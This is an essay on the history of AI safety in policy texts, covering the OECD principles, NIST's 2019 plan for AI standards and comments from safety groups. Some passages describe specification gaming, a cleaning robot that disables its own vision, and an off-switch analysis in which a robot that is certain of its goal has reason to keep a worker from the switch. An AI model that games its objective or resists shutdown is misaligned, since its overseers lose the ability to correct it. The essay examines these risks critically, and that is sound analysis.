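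On May 3, 2024, ministers revised the principles and added a paragraph to principle 1.4 about AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". It calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission such systems as needed. Ministers added the paragraph because of the risk that humans could lose control of AI. The OECD's report to its Council, dated April 24, 2024, cites discussions of that risk at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023.

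This brought the principle closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. "Undesired behaviour" covers more than safety risks, so it can include pursuing the wrong goal before anyone has been hurt. EPIC had gone further in its comments on the American research plan, which proposed a duty to terminate uncontrollable systems. Its director, Marc Rotenberg, was a member of AIGO, but the 2019 text did not require anyone to shut a system down. It said only, in its definition of the lifecycle, that the decision to retire a system could be made at any time during operation.

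The new paragraph also has gaps. The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies the whole duty, and the OECD does not say who must find the behaviour undesired. The company behind the video platform, for example, wants the watch time. An override mechanism helps only if somebody realises it is needed, which may not happen with the cleaning robot that disables its own vision. A developer also can't decommission a model once other people have downloaded copies.

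Ministers also moved the paragraphs on traceability and risk management from principle 1.4 to principle 1.5, on accountability:

| Subject | 2019 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Test of unreasonable risk | 1.4, for safety | 1.4, for safety and security |
| Overriding, repairing or decommissioning systems | Absent | 1.4 |
| Information integrity | Absent | 1.4 |
| Traceability | 1.4 | 1.5 |
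| Systematic risk management | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The OECD explained that traceability and risk management apply to all the principles, not only to safety. That is sensible, and developers are still supposed to manage safety risks. But risk management was the easiest part of the safety principle for an auditor to check, and it is now part of a general procedure. Its examples of risk now also include harmful bias, labour rights and intellectual property, and it lists safety under human rights.

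At the same time, the OECD added a paragraph on "information integrity" to the safety principle, in response to false content produced with generative AI. Under this paragraph, mechanisms should protect information integrity where technically feasible, while respecting freedom of expression. False content is a real problem, but it has little to do with whether a system works properly or stays under control. The OECD put safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse in principle 1.2 instead, together with human oversight. Matters that a safety engineer would handle together are now spread over three principles.

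### Adherents and reviews

Forty-two countries adhered to the Recommendation at its adoption: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023 there were 46. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and by August 2026 the OECD counted 47 adherents. This total is consistent with 38 members and nine non-members, although Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted ten non-members.

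The 2024 report to the Council was the first full review of the Recommendation. By January 2024 the OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 41 adherents had a national AI strategy. The OECD found that most of these strategies focus on growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, research investment, and skills. Safety is not among these common priorities. The examples under principle 1.4 included Canada's impact assessments for automated decisions in government, a Turkish data inventory and laws on self-driving cars, but no method for checking a system's objectives.

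The OECD concluded that there was evidence of progress on principle 1.4, and used nearly the same words for each of the other four. Its evidence came largely from national officials reporting on their own governments' policies. Counting policies can show that governments are active, but it can't show whether AI systems have become safer.

The OECD's newer *AI Index*, with data from February 2026, helps monitor how member countries implement the Recommendation. It doesn't fill this gap, because its five components follow the recommendations on national policy, such as research investment and skills, and none corresponds to principle 1.4. The OECD also cautions that the index is not an absolute measure of implementation. An OECD committee must send the Council the next full report by May 2029.

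## NIST's list of trustworthiness attributes, May to August 2019

The American order called for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI but did not list what makes a system trustworthy. NIST wrote such a list while preparing its plan for federal work on AI standards, and changed it twice in a hundred days. Between the first and final versions, NIST added safety and removed transparency and privacy, and it never included fairness.

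### Three versions in a hundred days

On May 1, 2019, three weeks before ministers adopted the OECD Principles, NIST published a request for information in the Federal Register (2019). One of its 18 suggested topics for comment was which standards would advance "trustworthy aspects" of AI, and NIST gave accuracy, transparency, security, privacy and robustness as examples. The word "safe" appears in the request only in the phrase "safe testing and deployment", which NIST took from the executive order. The absence of safety from the five attributes is weak evidence about NIST's priorities, since they were only examples and people could raise other subjects.

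NIST also replaced the order's definition of AI, which described federal investments, with one that a standards committee could use. The new definition covers software and hardware that can learn to solve complex problems, make predictions, or do tasks that require human-like perception, planning, communication or physical action.

According to NIST's final plan, the request drew 97 comments, and more than 400 people attended a workshop on May 30, about 215 in person and 210 by webcast. NIST released the draft plan on July 2 and took public comments until July 19. More than 40 organisations responded, according to NIST's *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*. NIST's *Public Comments* names the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, Microsoft, Hitachi and the health company Kaiser Permanente among the respondents. NIST then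 had three weeks to revise the draft before it submitted the plan on August 9. The plan doesn't report how many commenters wanted each attribute, so these figures don't measure support for safety.

The draft and the final plan each contain two lists, one in a text box on trustworthiness and one in the discussion of standards:

| Attribute | Request, May 1 | Draft text box, July 2 | Draft note on standards, July 2 | Final list, August 9 | Final text box, August 9 |
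|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explainability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resiliency | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objectivity | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
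| Robustness | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Transparency | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Fairness | No | No | No | No | No |

The final seven attributes are the six from the draft's note plus objectivity. (NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework has a different list of seven.) In the draft's text box, NIST had warned that "there still is much discussion" about which characteristics make AI systems trustworthy. It deleted this warning from the final version, which makes the list look more settled than it was.

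### What joined the list and what left it

NIST does not explain why it added safety. The most likely reason is that its staff went back to the agency's usual vocabulary. NIST's 2017 framework for cyber-physical systems grouped security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience under trustworthiness, and the final list contains all of these except privacy. Commenters may also have influenced the decision. Both the draft and the final plan quote at length from a comment by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which put safety first among the subjects AI standards could cover.

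The appendix on definitions covers "artificial intelligence" and "AI system" but none of the attributes. A committee could therefore read "safety" in the engineers' sense or in the broader sense of AI safety researchers, which includes harm from a badly specified goal. The plan comes closest to this concern in a passage on auditing tools, where NIST suggests that records of how people built and tested a system can help auditors document gaps between predicted and actual outcomes. Such an audit could expose a system that pursues the wrong goal, but only if somebody wrote down a prediction and can observe the result independently.

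Explainability replaced transparency, but the two are different. A bank could explain to each applicant why its program refused a loan without disclosing whose data it used to train the program. A company could also publish all its code and data and still be unable to explain a particular decision.

Robustness is a less clear case. NIST removed it from the list, but where the draft called for "trustworthy" AI, the final plan usually has the order's full phrase, "reliable, robust, and trustworthy". That may be why NIST removed robustness from the list, although reliability is in the phrase and also on the list.

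Of the seven attributes, objectivity is the closest to fairness, but a system can be objective in the ordinary sense and still be unfair. A hiring program that marks down every applicant with a gap in employment applies the same rule to everyone, but it may reject far more mothers than fathers.

Staff at GSA, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, noticed that the draft used the word "fairness" only once and suggested that it might deserve separate treatment. The final plan doesn't use the word outside its appendices. EPIC had urged adoption of the OECD Principles, which include fairness and transparency (EPIC, *NIST Publishes Plan For AI Technical Standards*, 2019). NIST cited those principles as an example of the broad agreement that standards should follow from, but did not adopt their headings.

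### Safety as an area and as an attribute

In the first of the plan's two main tables, NIST divides technical standards into nine areas: concepts and terminology, data and knowledge, human interaction, metrics, networking, performance testing, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. The table shows whether each area has approved standards available and whether it has others under development. Every area has both except trustworthiness, which has only standards under development.

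Safety therefore appears twice, as an area and as an attribute within the trustworthiness area. No other attribute has its own area. NIST notes that the areas overlap but does not explain how a safety standard differs from the safety part of a trustworthiness standard. The table is also slightly inconsistent, because if safety standards were available and safety is part of trustworthiness, then some trustworthiness standards were available too.

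The plan's inventory of standards bodies suggests that NIST understood safety largely as product safety. It includes an ISO committee on the safety of machinery and committees on drones and driverless industrial vehicles at ASTM, a private standards organisation. These committees write product safety standards of a kind that existed long before machine learning. Newer projects include one on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems at IEEE, an engineering association. SC 42, the international committee on AI, had projects on trustworthiness, the robustness of neural networks, bias and risk management, but none with "safety" in its title.

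Because safety has its own area, specialists in vehicles or medical devices can continue their safety work even if a committee on trustworthiness spends all its time on explainability. But there is a risk that neither group will address harms from badly specified goals. Machinery experts may regard them as a problem for AI researchers, while the committee on trustworthiness may assume that safety experts are handling them.

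NIST gave safety less attention in its publicity over time. When it released the draft, NIST named safety among the categories that needed standards, and its director promised to make the most of AI "while ensuring safety, privacy and security". The August announcement of the final plan does not mention safety, and in it Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, named public trust, security and privacy as critical considerations. This fits the administration's other documents from 2019, which covered security more than accidents, though press releases are a poor guide to how standards committees will behave.

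### Subjects that NIST called non-technical

The plan's second table covers standards on societal and ethical considerations, governance, and privacy. In the draft, NIST had called these "additional" AI-related standards that could inform policy decisions. The final plan called them "non-technical standards", a distinction similar to one that Microsoft's *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019) had proposed.

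Societal and ethical considerations lost the most ground. NIST reported broad agreement that AI standards had to take them into account, but it was unsure how to do this or whether there was enough scientific basis for it. It wanted specialists in law and ethics to consider them. The question was still open on NIST's web page *Plan for Federal AI Standards Engagement*, last updated in April 2022. Fairness, which most naturally belongs under this heading, was therefore not among the attributes for which the plan sought metrics. The plan does ask agencies to favour standards that identify and minimise bias, but this is a criterion for choosing standards, not an attribute to measure in an AI system.

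This division did not depend on what engineers could measure. The plan's appendix on tools includes an IBM toolkit with seventy fairness metrics. The appendix also lists several tools for testing resistance to attack, but none that it describes as measuring safety. NIST could reply that the seventy metrics show why fairness is an ethical matter, because somebody has to choose among them based on values.

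But the same is true of safety. Suppose a city allows delivery robots on its pavements. Engineers can measure how often the robots knock people over, but not how many falls are acceptable in return for cheaper deliveries. By treating safety as technical, NIST justified research into metrics and tests for it, but made it easier to overlook that someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

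The plan also departs from its own division by including safety in its section on legal, ethical and societal issues. That section names three points of some consensus. The third, new in the final version, is that standards should help AI systems "function in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles". This closely follows the fourth OECD principle, and NIST took the sentence from the *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019), by the Future of Life Institute and two university centres, Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. NIST therefore treated safety as a technical area, an attribute of trustworthiness and a point of agreement about ethics.

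Governance changed least, because committees had already written standards on how organisations should direct and control their information technology. NIST thought these standards applied equally to AI, though they might need additions. The plan mentions accountability in its text box on trustworthiness and its passage on auditing tools, but not in its list of what trustworthiness standards should cover.

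Privacy was on the list in May but not in August. Its removal had little effect, because privacy standards already existed and the technical area for data includes data privacy. NIST wrote that privacy considerations should be included in any standard on collecting, processing, sharing, storing or disposing of personal information. This is a clearer instruction than the plan gives for most of the attributes that stayed on the list.

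### Why NIST thought safety standards were not ready

NIST judged that six of its nine technical areas were more ready for standards than the other three: terminology, data, human interaction, metrics, networking and performance testing. It also considered standards for particular industries more ready. Standards for AI safety, risk management, and aspects of trustworthiness such as explainability and security were "in their formative stages", and NIST thought they would especially benefit from research that gave them a strong technical basis.

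This helps explain why the table lists safety standards as available. Standards existed for machines with known hazards, but the research needed for standards on the behaviour of learning systems was at an early stage. Federal planners had made a similar distinction in their 2016 research plan.

NIST's warning that premature standards can impede innovation applies most directly to these unready areas. A premature safety standard could also give false assurance. If a committee required every cleaning robot to pass a test in a room with ten vases, manufacturers could build robots that recognise vases and still knock over lamps. Buyers would then learn very little from a certificate about how the robot behaves in their homes.

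But waiting also has a drawback, because companies keep selling systems while researchers work on the measurements. NIST gave no criteria for deciding when AI safety would be ready.

NIST's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones is a further obstacle. For the machine with a rotating blade, a prescriptive rule would specify the brake, while a performance-based rule would require the blade to stop within one second and let the maker choose the brake. Performance-based rules suit a technology that changes quickly, but a committee can write one only if it can state the result it wants, which is still an unsolved problem for misspecified objectives. Committees are therefore more likely to begin with rules about process, such as documenting a system's goals and monitoring it after release.

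Standards for particular industries could help in the meantime, because regulators there already knew which injuries they wanted to prevent. NIST cited a proposal by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical software that keeps learning after it reaches patients. The FDA was considering overseeing the software throughout its lifecycle, which would allow it to change while ensuring that it remained safe and effective.

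### The four recommendations

NIST recommended that the federal government:

1. **Build up its own expertise.** A coordinator should track agencies' needs for AI standards, and staff who work on standards should have a clear career path.
2. **Support research on trustworthiness.** Researchers should find out how standards can include its various attributes, and should develop metrics and data sets for assessing them.
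3. **Work with the private sector.** Agencies and companies should together develop benchmarks, test environments and standards.
4. **Engage internationally.** The government should promote American priorities, exchange information with like-minded countries, and follow what other governments do on AI standards.

None of these is specifically about safety. The second would help safety most, since NIST had concluded that safety standards needed research. But NIST wanted researchers to concentrate on methods that people could easily understand and obtain, and that committees could later turn into standards. This focus is sensible for an agency that needs usable results, but it favours attributes that are already fairly easy to measure, such as accuracy, over the open problems in AI safety.

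Later events fit that concern. NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 2022, describes how the government had carried out the plan. Under the second recommendation, NIST had begun research on explainable AI, bias, security, users' trust in AI, and evaluation. This list omits safety but includes bias, which falls largely under what the plan had called non-technical. Some of the work on evaluation and security could still have helped safety. The report covers only the most notable activities, so NIST may have done safety work that the report leaves out.

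Progress on the first recommendation was mixed. The government appointed Elham Tabassi of NIST as its coordinator for AI standards, and in April 2021 it set up a working group of agencies. But when Tabassi surveyed the agencies, their direct participation in AI standards was minimal, and some that wanted to do more lacked the resources. In July 2024 NIST (2024) published another plan for AI standards, after receiving 57 comments on the draft.

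### Who decides which risks to accept

In the draft, NIST wrote that it was ultimately up to "system owners" to decide which risks to accept, mitigate or avoid. The three organisations that had proposed the sentence on robust, secure and safe systems asked NIST to delete the sentence about system owners. NIST kept it, but in the final plan "system owners and users" decide "within existing regulations and policies".

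The second change matters more. A carmaker has to meet vehicle safety rules, whatever risks it is willing to accept. But where no rule covers a risk, the sentence still leaves the decision to the owner and the users.

Many of the people at risk are neither owners nor users. If a hospital buys a program that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, the hospital is the owner and the nurses are the users. The patients bear most of the risk, but under NIST's sentence they have no part in the decision. NIST had recognised that the harm can reach other people, because earlier in the same paragraph it mentions risks to "individuals, communities, and society at large".

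There is a practical case for NIST's approach, since NIST is not a regulator and an owner usually knows more than a standards committee about where and how it will use a system. A commenter at GSA called the passage an important caveat, especially in government, where the "safest" approach is to default to the strictest one. But NIST's sentence differs from the ISO/IEC guide, which bases tolerable risk on society's values rather than those of owners and users. A standard based on NIST's sentence could require the hospital to record which risks it accepts without limiting how large they are.

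## What AI safety organisations asked NIST to write

NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* lists answers to its request of May 1, 2019, from Google, Amazon, Bank of America and dozens of other companies and trade associations. Four of the answers came from groups that did research on AI safety or its governance. CSET wrote on May 31, the deadline NIST (2019) had first set. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019), at Oxford, wrote on June 6 on behalf of itself, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, two researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on the risks of new technologies. Berkeley's Center for Human Compatible AI followed on June 7, and OpenAI on June 10.

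None of the four organisations asked NIST to replace the word "trustworthy", but they meant different things by it and wanted different things from NIST.

### Two definitions that cover the wrong goal

OpenAI (2019) defined "trustworthiness and AI safety" together, as the techniques that give people enough confidence in an autonomous system to deploy it, rather than presenting safety as one attribute of trustworthiness. Its examples were guarantees that a system won't physically harm people, systems that check with humans before critical decisions, and recommendations that respect human constraints and the wider context. For further examples, it referred NIST to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and to a list of "specification gaming" cases, in which a system meets its goal as literally stated but not as intended.

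This definition is broad enough to include a badly specified goal, but it depends on how much confidence is enough, and for whom. OpenAI also wanted assurance that powerful systems would follow the values that "their developers or operators" gave them. A video platform that values watch time could meet that condition even if its recommendations made some teenagers ill, although OpenAI's example about the wider context suggests that it wanted a broader test.

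CSET (2019) defined a trustworthy system as one that "consistently works as intended" throughout its "prescribed domain of use". CSET said a system might fail to do this because of an attack, a misspecified goal, or a difference between the environments in which it is trained and used. By this definition, the cleaning robot that disables its own vision is untrustworthy, because its designer intended a clean room, regardless of what its reward function rewarded. CSET thus included the central problem of AI safety research in the government's term, more explicitly than the OECD had nine days earlier.

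The definition's phrase "prescribed domain" leaves out cases such as a driver reading email while a driver-assistance system steers, whereas the OECD's safety principle covers foreseeable misuse. The phrase "as intended" does not help when the problem is what the maker intended, as it may be with the video platform.

CSET wanted the list of attributes to vary by system. It suggested that people might want unbiased AI in criminal justice, interpretable AI in self-driving cars, and military AI that withstands attacks and changes in its surroundings. It then asked what these words meant exactly, since no common metrics existed. CSET argued that without metrics, developers could be too careless and endanger the public, or too cautious and hold back useful products.

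### Somewhere to test

OpenAI told NIST that developers did not yet agree on what a standard for assuring safety would be. It used a research project it had not yet published as an example of how one might emerge. In the project, researchers build virtual worlds full of hazards, where a simulated agent has to learn a task without causing damage. At first, researchers use these worlds only to compare algorithms. Later, the field might settle on a fixed set of worlds, and a company that wanted to put an agent in a factory could first use that set to test whether the agent explores safely.

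This would turn part of the 2016 research agenda into a test an inspector could score. Like any fixed test, it could pass an agent that is safe in the standard worlds but dangerous in a factory that differs from them. OpenAI suspected that testing finished products would not be enough. It expected that developers would have to apply many safety techniques while building a system, such as training it in agreed environments or giving it extra objectives that encourage safe behaviour.

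OpenAI proposed an "AI Safety Testbed" at NIST, modelled on the agency's existing testbed for manufacturing robots. It would have a computing cluster for assessing systems, a small robotics facility for trying safety techniques on real machines, and a software testing suite open to everyone, including companies. OpenAI also wanted NIST to hold safety workshops for people from industry, academia and government.

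CSET's request was larger and less specific to safety. It called standards the last step in a long process that starts with basic research on how systems fail, how to measure the likelihood of failure, and how to check for it in a laboratory. Researchers would first classify the uses of AI, then assess how a system could fail in each use and how bad the harm would be, and only then create metrics. For this work, CSET proposed a National AI Testbed, a digital platform with public and non-public data, code and test environments. The testbed would also let approved researchers study models that their developers considered too risky to publish. CSET's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had declined to release in full that year because of possible misuse.

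OpenAI's other proposal was for NIST to define a well-formed prediction and a way to measure a forecaster's track record. Experts often disagree about what AI will soon be able to do, and nobody tracks whose predictions turn out to be right. A well-formed prediction would name an unambiguous event, a probability and a date. The track record would use a rule such as the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. OpenAI cited a forecast that gave a 5% chance that Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria before 2020. He stayed in office, so the forecast scores 0.05² = 0.0025. It would have scored 0.95² = 0.9025 if he had left. A reliable record of this kind would have helped NIST with its worry about writing standards too early or too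 late.

### Standards for research as well as products

The Center for the Governance of AI and its partners advised NIST to write standards that would help put the OECD Principles into practice, especially those on transparency and on robustness, security and safety. They quoted the safety principle at length, including its criterion that AI systems not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

Their main argument was economic. Companies adopt standards to satisfy customers, improve their reputation or gain some protection in court. These incentives are strongest when a standard affects a sale. A hospital buying diagnostic software may insist on a standard for accuracy, but no customer is involved when a laboratory trains an experimental system. The demand NIST could observe would therefore understate the need for safety standards in research, and the group concluded that without more government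 involvement "this need will not be met".

CSET (2019) made a similar argument in its July comments on the draft plan, citing MLPerf, an early industry benchmark that had focused on things like training performance rather than safety and security. MLPerf is weak evidence, because it is only one benchmark and was designed to measure speed, but the argument is sound for harms to people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

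The group offered five ideas for standards:

1. **Certificates of robust training.** A developer would train a model by a specified procedure and pass tests that guarantee a degree of resistance to hostile or unfamiliar inputs.
2. **Levels of explainability.** A score would reflect who can understand an explanation, how complete it is, and whether it describes what the algorithm really did or only rationalises the result afterwards.
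3. **Explanations in the user's vocabulary.** A common structure would let systems explain themselves in the terms of finance or medicine.
4. **A process for safe development.** Before implementing a system, researchers would record a precise specification, the measures taken to make it robust, and the methods for checking it. Alternatively, a standard could sort projects by risk and prescribe precautions for each level.
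5. **Machine-readable declarations.** Developers would state certain facts about a system in a standard format, including which side effects they had considered and how they had tried to reduce them.

The declaration of side effects and the process standard bear most directly on accidents. A declaration would not establish that a robot avoids side effects such as breaking a vase, but it would show whether the designers had considered them, and an auditor could check that it exists. Under the process standard, an auditor could similarly use a checklist to confirm that the designers had written a specification, but even a precise specification could be wrong.

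The group wanted NIST to signal that future government contracts would require compliance with standards, and that these requirements would cover safety during research and development as well as use. Like CSET, it proposed a national testbed, but its version would coordinate several facilities that NIST already ran. It acknowledged that standards might unofficially protect companies that follow them from liability, and that the cost of compliance might keep smaller companies out of the market.

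### The argument against fixed objectives

The Center for Human Compatible AI had a more basic complaint. It wrote that nearly all AI follows one "standard model", in which people give a machine an explicit objective and the machine optimises it. For example, a chess program maximises its probability of winning, and a reinforcement learning system maximises expected reward. Control theory, statistics and operations research have the same structure. In each case, people supply the objective and the method assumes it is correct.

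The center considered this a mistake, because people can't specify their objectives fully and correctly in real situations. They may not even know what they prefer until they have experienced it. Optimising the wrong objective can do unlimited harm, and a more capable machine can do more of it. As an existing example, the center cited social media algorithms that maximise clicks, which it believed had already caused serious harm. On this account, designers should expect any objective they write down to be misspecified, so checking it more carefully would not be enough.

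Its alternative is the *assistance game*, a model in which a machine tries to help a human. Unlike the standard model, it assumes that the machine's payoff is the same as the human's and that the machine starts out uncertain what that payoff is. The center told NIST that such a machine provably defers to the human, for example by letting the human switch it off.

Suppose a cleaning robot finds a pile of papers on the office floor. It thinks there is a 90% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to the office worker. There is a 10% chance that they include a signed contract, and then throwing them out costs the worker 50. The robot has three options:

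- **Throw them out at once.** The expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.
- **Do nothing.** The payoff is 0.
- **Start slowly and let the worker switch it off.** If the papers are rubbish, the worker lets it continue, and the payoff is 10. If the contract is there, the worker stops it, and the payoff is 0. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, even though it believes the papers are probably rubbish. More generally, let *u* be the value of the robot's plan to the human. Acting at once is worth E[*u*], the average of *u* over the robot's beliefs, and doing nothing is worth 0. Letting an informed human decide is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never less than either, and is more than both whenever the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad.

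The safety of the assistance game comes entirely from the machine's uncertainty. The standard model is the extreme case in which the machine is certain from the start. A robot that is sure the papers are rubbish expects 10 whether it waits or not, so it gains nothing from the switch. If waiting has any disadvantage, the robot has a reason to go ahead, and even to keep the worker away from the switch.

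The argument is open to attack because it assumes that the human chooses correctly. If the worker makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether or not the contract is there, waiting is worth 9 − 14*e*, and the robot does better to ignore the worker once *e* is above about 0.36. The robot's beliefs also have to include the truth as a possibility. If it has never considered that papers on a floor might be important, it will be wrongly certain that they aren't, and it will not defer. An office also has many workers, who may want different things. The center acknowledged that it was still extending the theory to several people and to human imperfection.

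No standards committee could have required assistance games in 2019. Even if the theory had been finished, an inspector would have needed a way to check that a trained system has the uncertainty the proof requires. But the center also made proposals that did not depend on the theory.

It proposed that auditors look for more than bugs and security holes. They would identify what a system can affect, including people's state of mind, define benefit and harm for those effects, and then study whether the system does good on balance. Software with enough American users would need an outside study that followed groups of users for periods of a month to ten years and measured, for example, whether they regretted using it and whether their attention or memory had changed. Where the company could vary something at random, the study could separate the software's effects from the habits of the people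 who choose to use it.

Such a study might well have caught the video platform that recommends extreme dieting, because it measures what happens to viewers whether or not the system met its goal. Its main drawback is how long it takes, since a company may replace its algorithm many times in ten years.

The center also wanted companies to discuss publicly the possible side effects of their systems, much as builders file environmental impact reports. It wanted funding agencies to reward researchers for discussing the risks of their own work. The National Science Foundation already asked applicants to state the "broader impacts" of their work, but only the beneficial ones.

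### From the July comments to the final plan

Safety was already on both of NIST's lists when it published its draft on July 2, so nobody had to ask for it. NIST lists 43 sets of comments on the draft, including one from CSET but none from OpenAI or the Center for Human Compatible AI. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity again wrote with the Leverhulme researchers, and made ten requests.

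The joint group's greatest success was its sentence on robust, secure and safe systems, which NIST adopted word for word in its plan. The group had recommended the sentence because it came from an OECD principle that the United States had already endorsed and that several answers to the May request had echoed. However, the sentence states only the principle's aim. It leaves out the OECD's conditions of use and its test of unreasonable risk, which the group had quoted in June and which a regulator could apply.

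NIST may also have adopted wording verbatim partly because its comment form required "specific replacement text". Respondents therefore supplied finished sentences, and NIST used many of them. Intel (2019) had more success than the joint group, with at least five of its recommendations appearing almost word for word in the final plan. These include the statement that "standards flow from principles" and a recommendation that descriptions of how people use AI cover the practical implications for those affected.

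Intel, the chip company, also proposed that auditing tools should document "gaps between predicted and achieved outcomes", because recording unintended consequences helps developers reduce harm in later versions. NIST adopted this almost unchanged, and it is the passage in the plan closest to the problem of misspecified goals. The joint group had asked NIST to add wording on the "broader consequences" of using a system to the same sentence, but NIST did not use it.

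NIST's draft said that the degree to which standards include ethical considerations should depend on the degree of risk to humans. The joint group wanted to delete this statement because it might suggest that some AI systems need little or no ethical consideration. Intel wanted to expand it to cover the "type, likelihood, degree, and consequence of risk", and NIST adopted Intel's version.

### Accountability, fairness and objectivity

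The joint group asked NIST to add "fairness and accountability" to the attributes in the draft's text box. The group called fairness central to trustworthy AI because bias in algorithms was widespread, and it warned that without accountability the public would soon become disillusioned with the idea of trustworthiness. NIST added accountability to the final text box but not fairness.

The group was only partly responsible for the plan's attention to accountability. IBM (2019) asked NIST to bring people together to create "an overall AI accountability framework". SIIA (2019), a trade association for software companies, wanted NIST to prioritise tools for accountability and auditing, especially for systems that decide on credit and jobs. The final plan has a new sentence on such tools that closely follows SIIA's wording about the risks of "particular sectors and applications".

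IBM also named fairness as an important aspect of trustworthy AI, along with explainability, robustness and transparency, and wanted all four in both the framework and the documentation of uses. Intel asked NIST to add "maximizing transparency" to a passage about reducing bias. NIST adopted none of these requests, so a lack of industry interest doesn't explain why its final list omits fairness and transparency. But GSA staff had suggested that fairness might be a separate subject from trustworthiness, which is close to how NIST treated it.

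NIST added "objectivity" to the final plan without explanation. The word is not in the July comments from the joint group, CSET, Intel, IBM, SIIA, GSA or Microsoft. It may be NIST's substitute for "fairness", chosen because it sounds more like something a laboratory can measure. The timing fits, since NIST turned down "fairness" in the same revision. This is an inference, and the word could equally have come from another respondent or from NIST's own staff.

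### What NIST did not accept

The table shows what became of the main July requests. NIST did not publish its reasons.

| Request | Who made it | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence on robust, secure and safe systems | Joint group | Adopted word for word |
| Testing for security | Joint group | Adopted |
| Accountability as an attribute | Joint group | Added to the text box only |
| Fairness as an aspect of trustworthiness | Joint group, IBM | Not adopted |
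| Deleting the sentence on owners' risk choices | Joint group | Kept, with qualifications |
| "Safe and trustworthy" products in government purchasing | Joint group | Not adopted |
| A "principled, but flexible" approach to choosing standards | Joint group | Not adopted |
| National AI Testbed | CSET | Not adopted |
| Naming the international bodies to prioritise | CSET | Not adopted |
| Stressing areas that industry neglects, such as safety | CSET | Not adopted |
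| Documenting gaps between predicted and achieved outcomes | Intel | Adopted nearly word for word |

The joint group wanted NIST to delete the sentence on owners because it left out how owners' choices affect everyone else. NIST's qualification about existing regulations only partly addresses that objection.

Three of the four safety submissions asked for a testbed, and CSET asked again in July. The final plan recommends testbeds in general but does not propose a national one. Funding may be the reason, since the joint group had noted in June that its proposals might need an act of Congress. NIST partly answered the requests about international bodies by adding a statement that the plan "intentionally does not single out" any standards organisation.

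On purchasing, the joint group asked NIST to insert "safe and trustworthy" before "standard-based" where the draft spoke of agencies "procuring and deploying standard-based products and services". Purchasing is one of the few ways a voluntary standard becomes an obligation, so this small change might have had more effect than the sentence NIST adopted. Industry had urged caution about relying on standards in purchasing. Microsoft observed that in a young market there may be no standards for buyers to cite, and ITI's *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"* (2019), from another technology trade association, warned that requiring specific standards could limit competition and raise costs.

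### Who brought safety into the plan

AI safety researchers wrote to NIST, used its vocabulary, and proposed definitions of trustworthiness that included their own concerns. If trustworthiness had absorbed safety from outside, we would expect them to have resisted the term or stayed away. Their participation is only moderately strong evidence that they liked the term, because NIST had asked about trustworthy AI and they were answering its questions. CSET, for example, said that it was using the phrase as the executive order did. But they also went further than they had to. The Center for Human Compatible AI repeated the five attributes from NIST's May request but replaced accuracy with safety.

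The four submissions probably had some influence on the draft as well. NIST did not include safety among its examples in May but did in July, after all four had arrived. NIST also wrote in the draft that standards for "AI safety" were at a formative stage and needed research first, as CSET, OpenAI and the joint group had each told it. The timing doesn't prove that the submissions had an influence, because safety was already part of NIST's vocabulary and had other supporters. For instance, *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement* (Ferguson, 2019), from the health company Kaiser Permanente, asked for research on metrics that would include safety.

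So AI safety advocates helped get safety into the plan, but mostly as a word and an aim. The plan has no standard for safe research, no safety testbed and no warning that markets will neglect safety, and it never mentions misspecified objectives. The Center for Human Compatible AI had argued to NIST that researchers choose topics where they expect funding and colleagues, so federal endorsement of the term "AI safety" could by itself draw people into the field, before anyone was ready to write a standard.

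## From a list to a statute and a risk framework, 2020 to 2026

### Principles for the government's own AI

In December 2020 President Trump gave federal agencies a list of AI principles that they had to follow. Executive Order 13960, which the Federal Register (2020) published on December 8, has the title "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government". The word "trustworthy" occurs in the title but not in the provisions. These set out nine principles for designing, developing, buying and using AI:

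1. Lawful and respectful of the nation's values
2. Purposeful and performance-driven
3. Accurate, reliable and effective
4. Safe, secure and resilient
5. Understandable
6. Responsible and traceable
7. Regularly monitored
8. Transparent
9. Accountable

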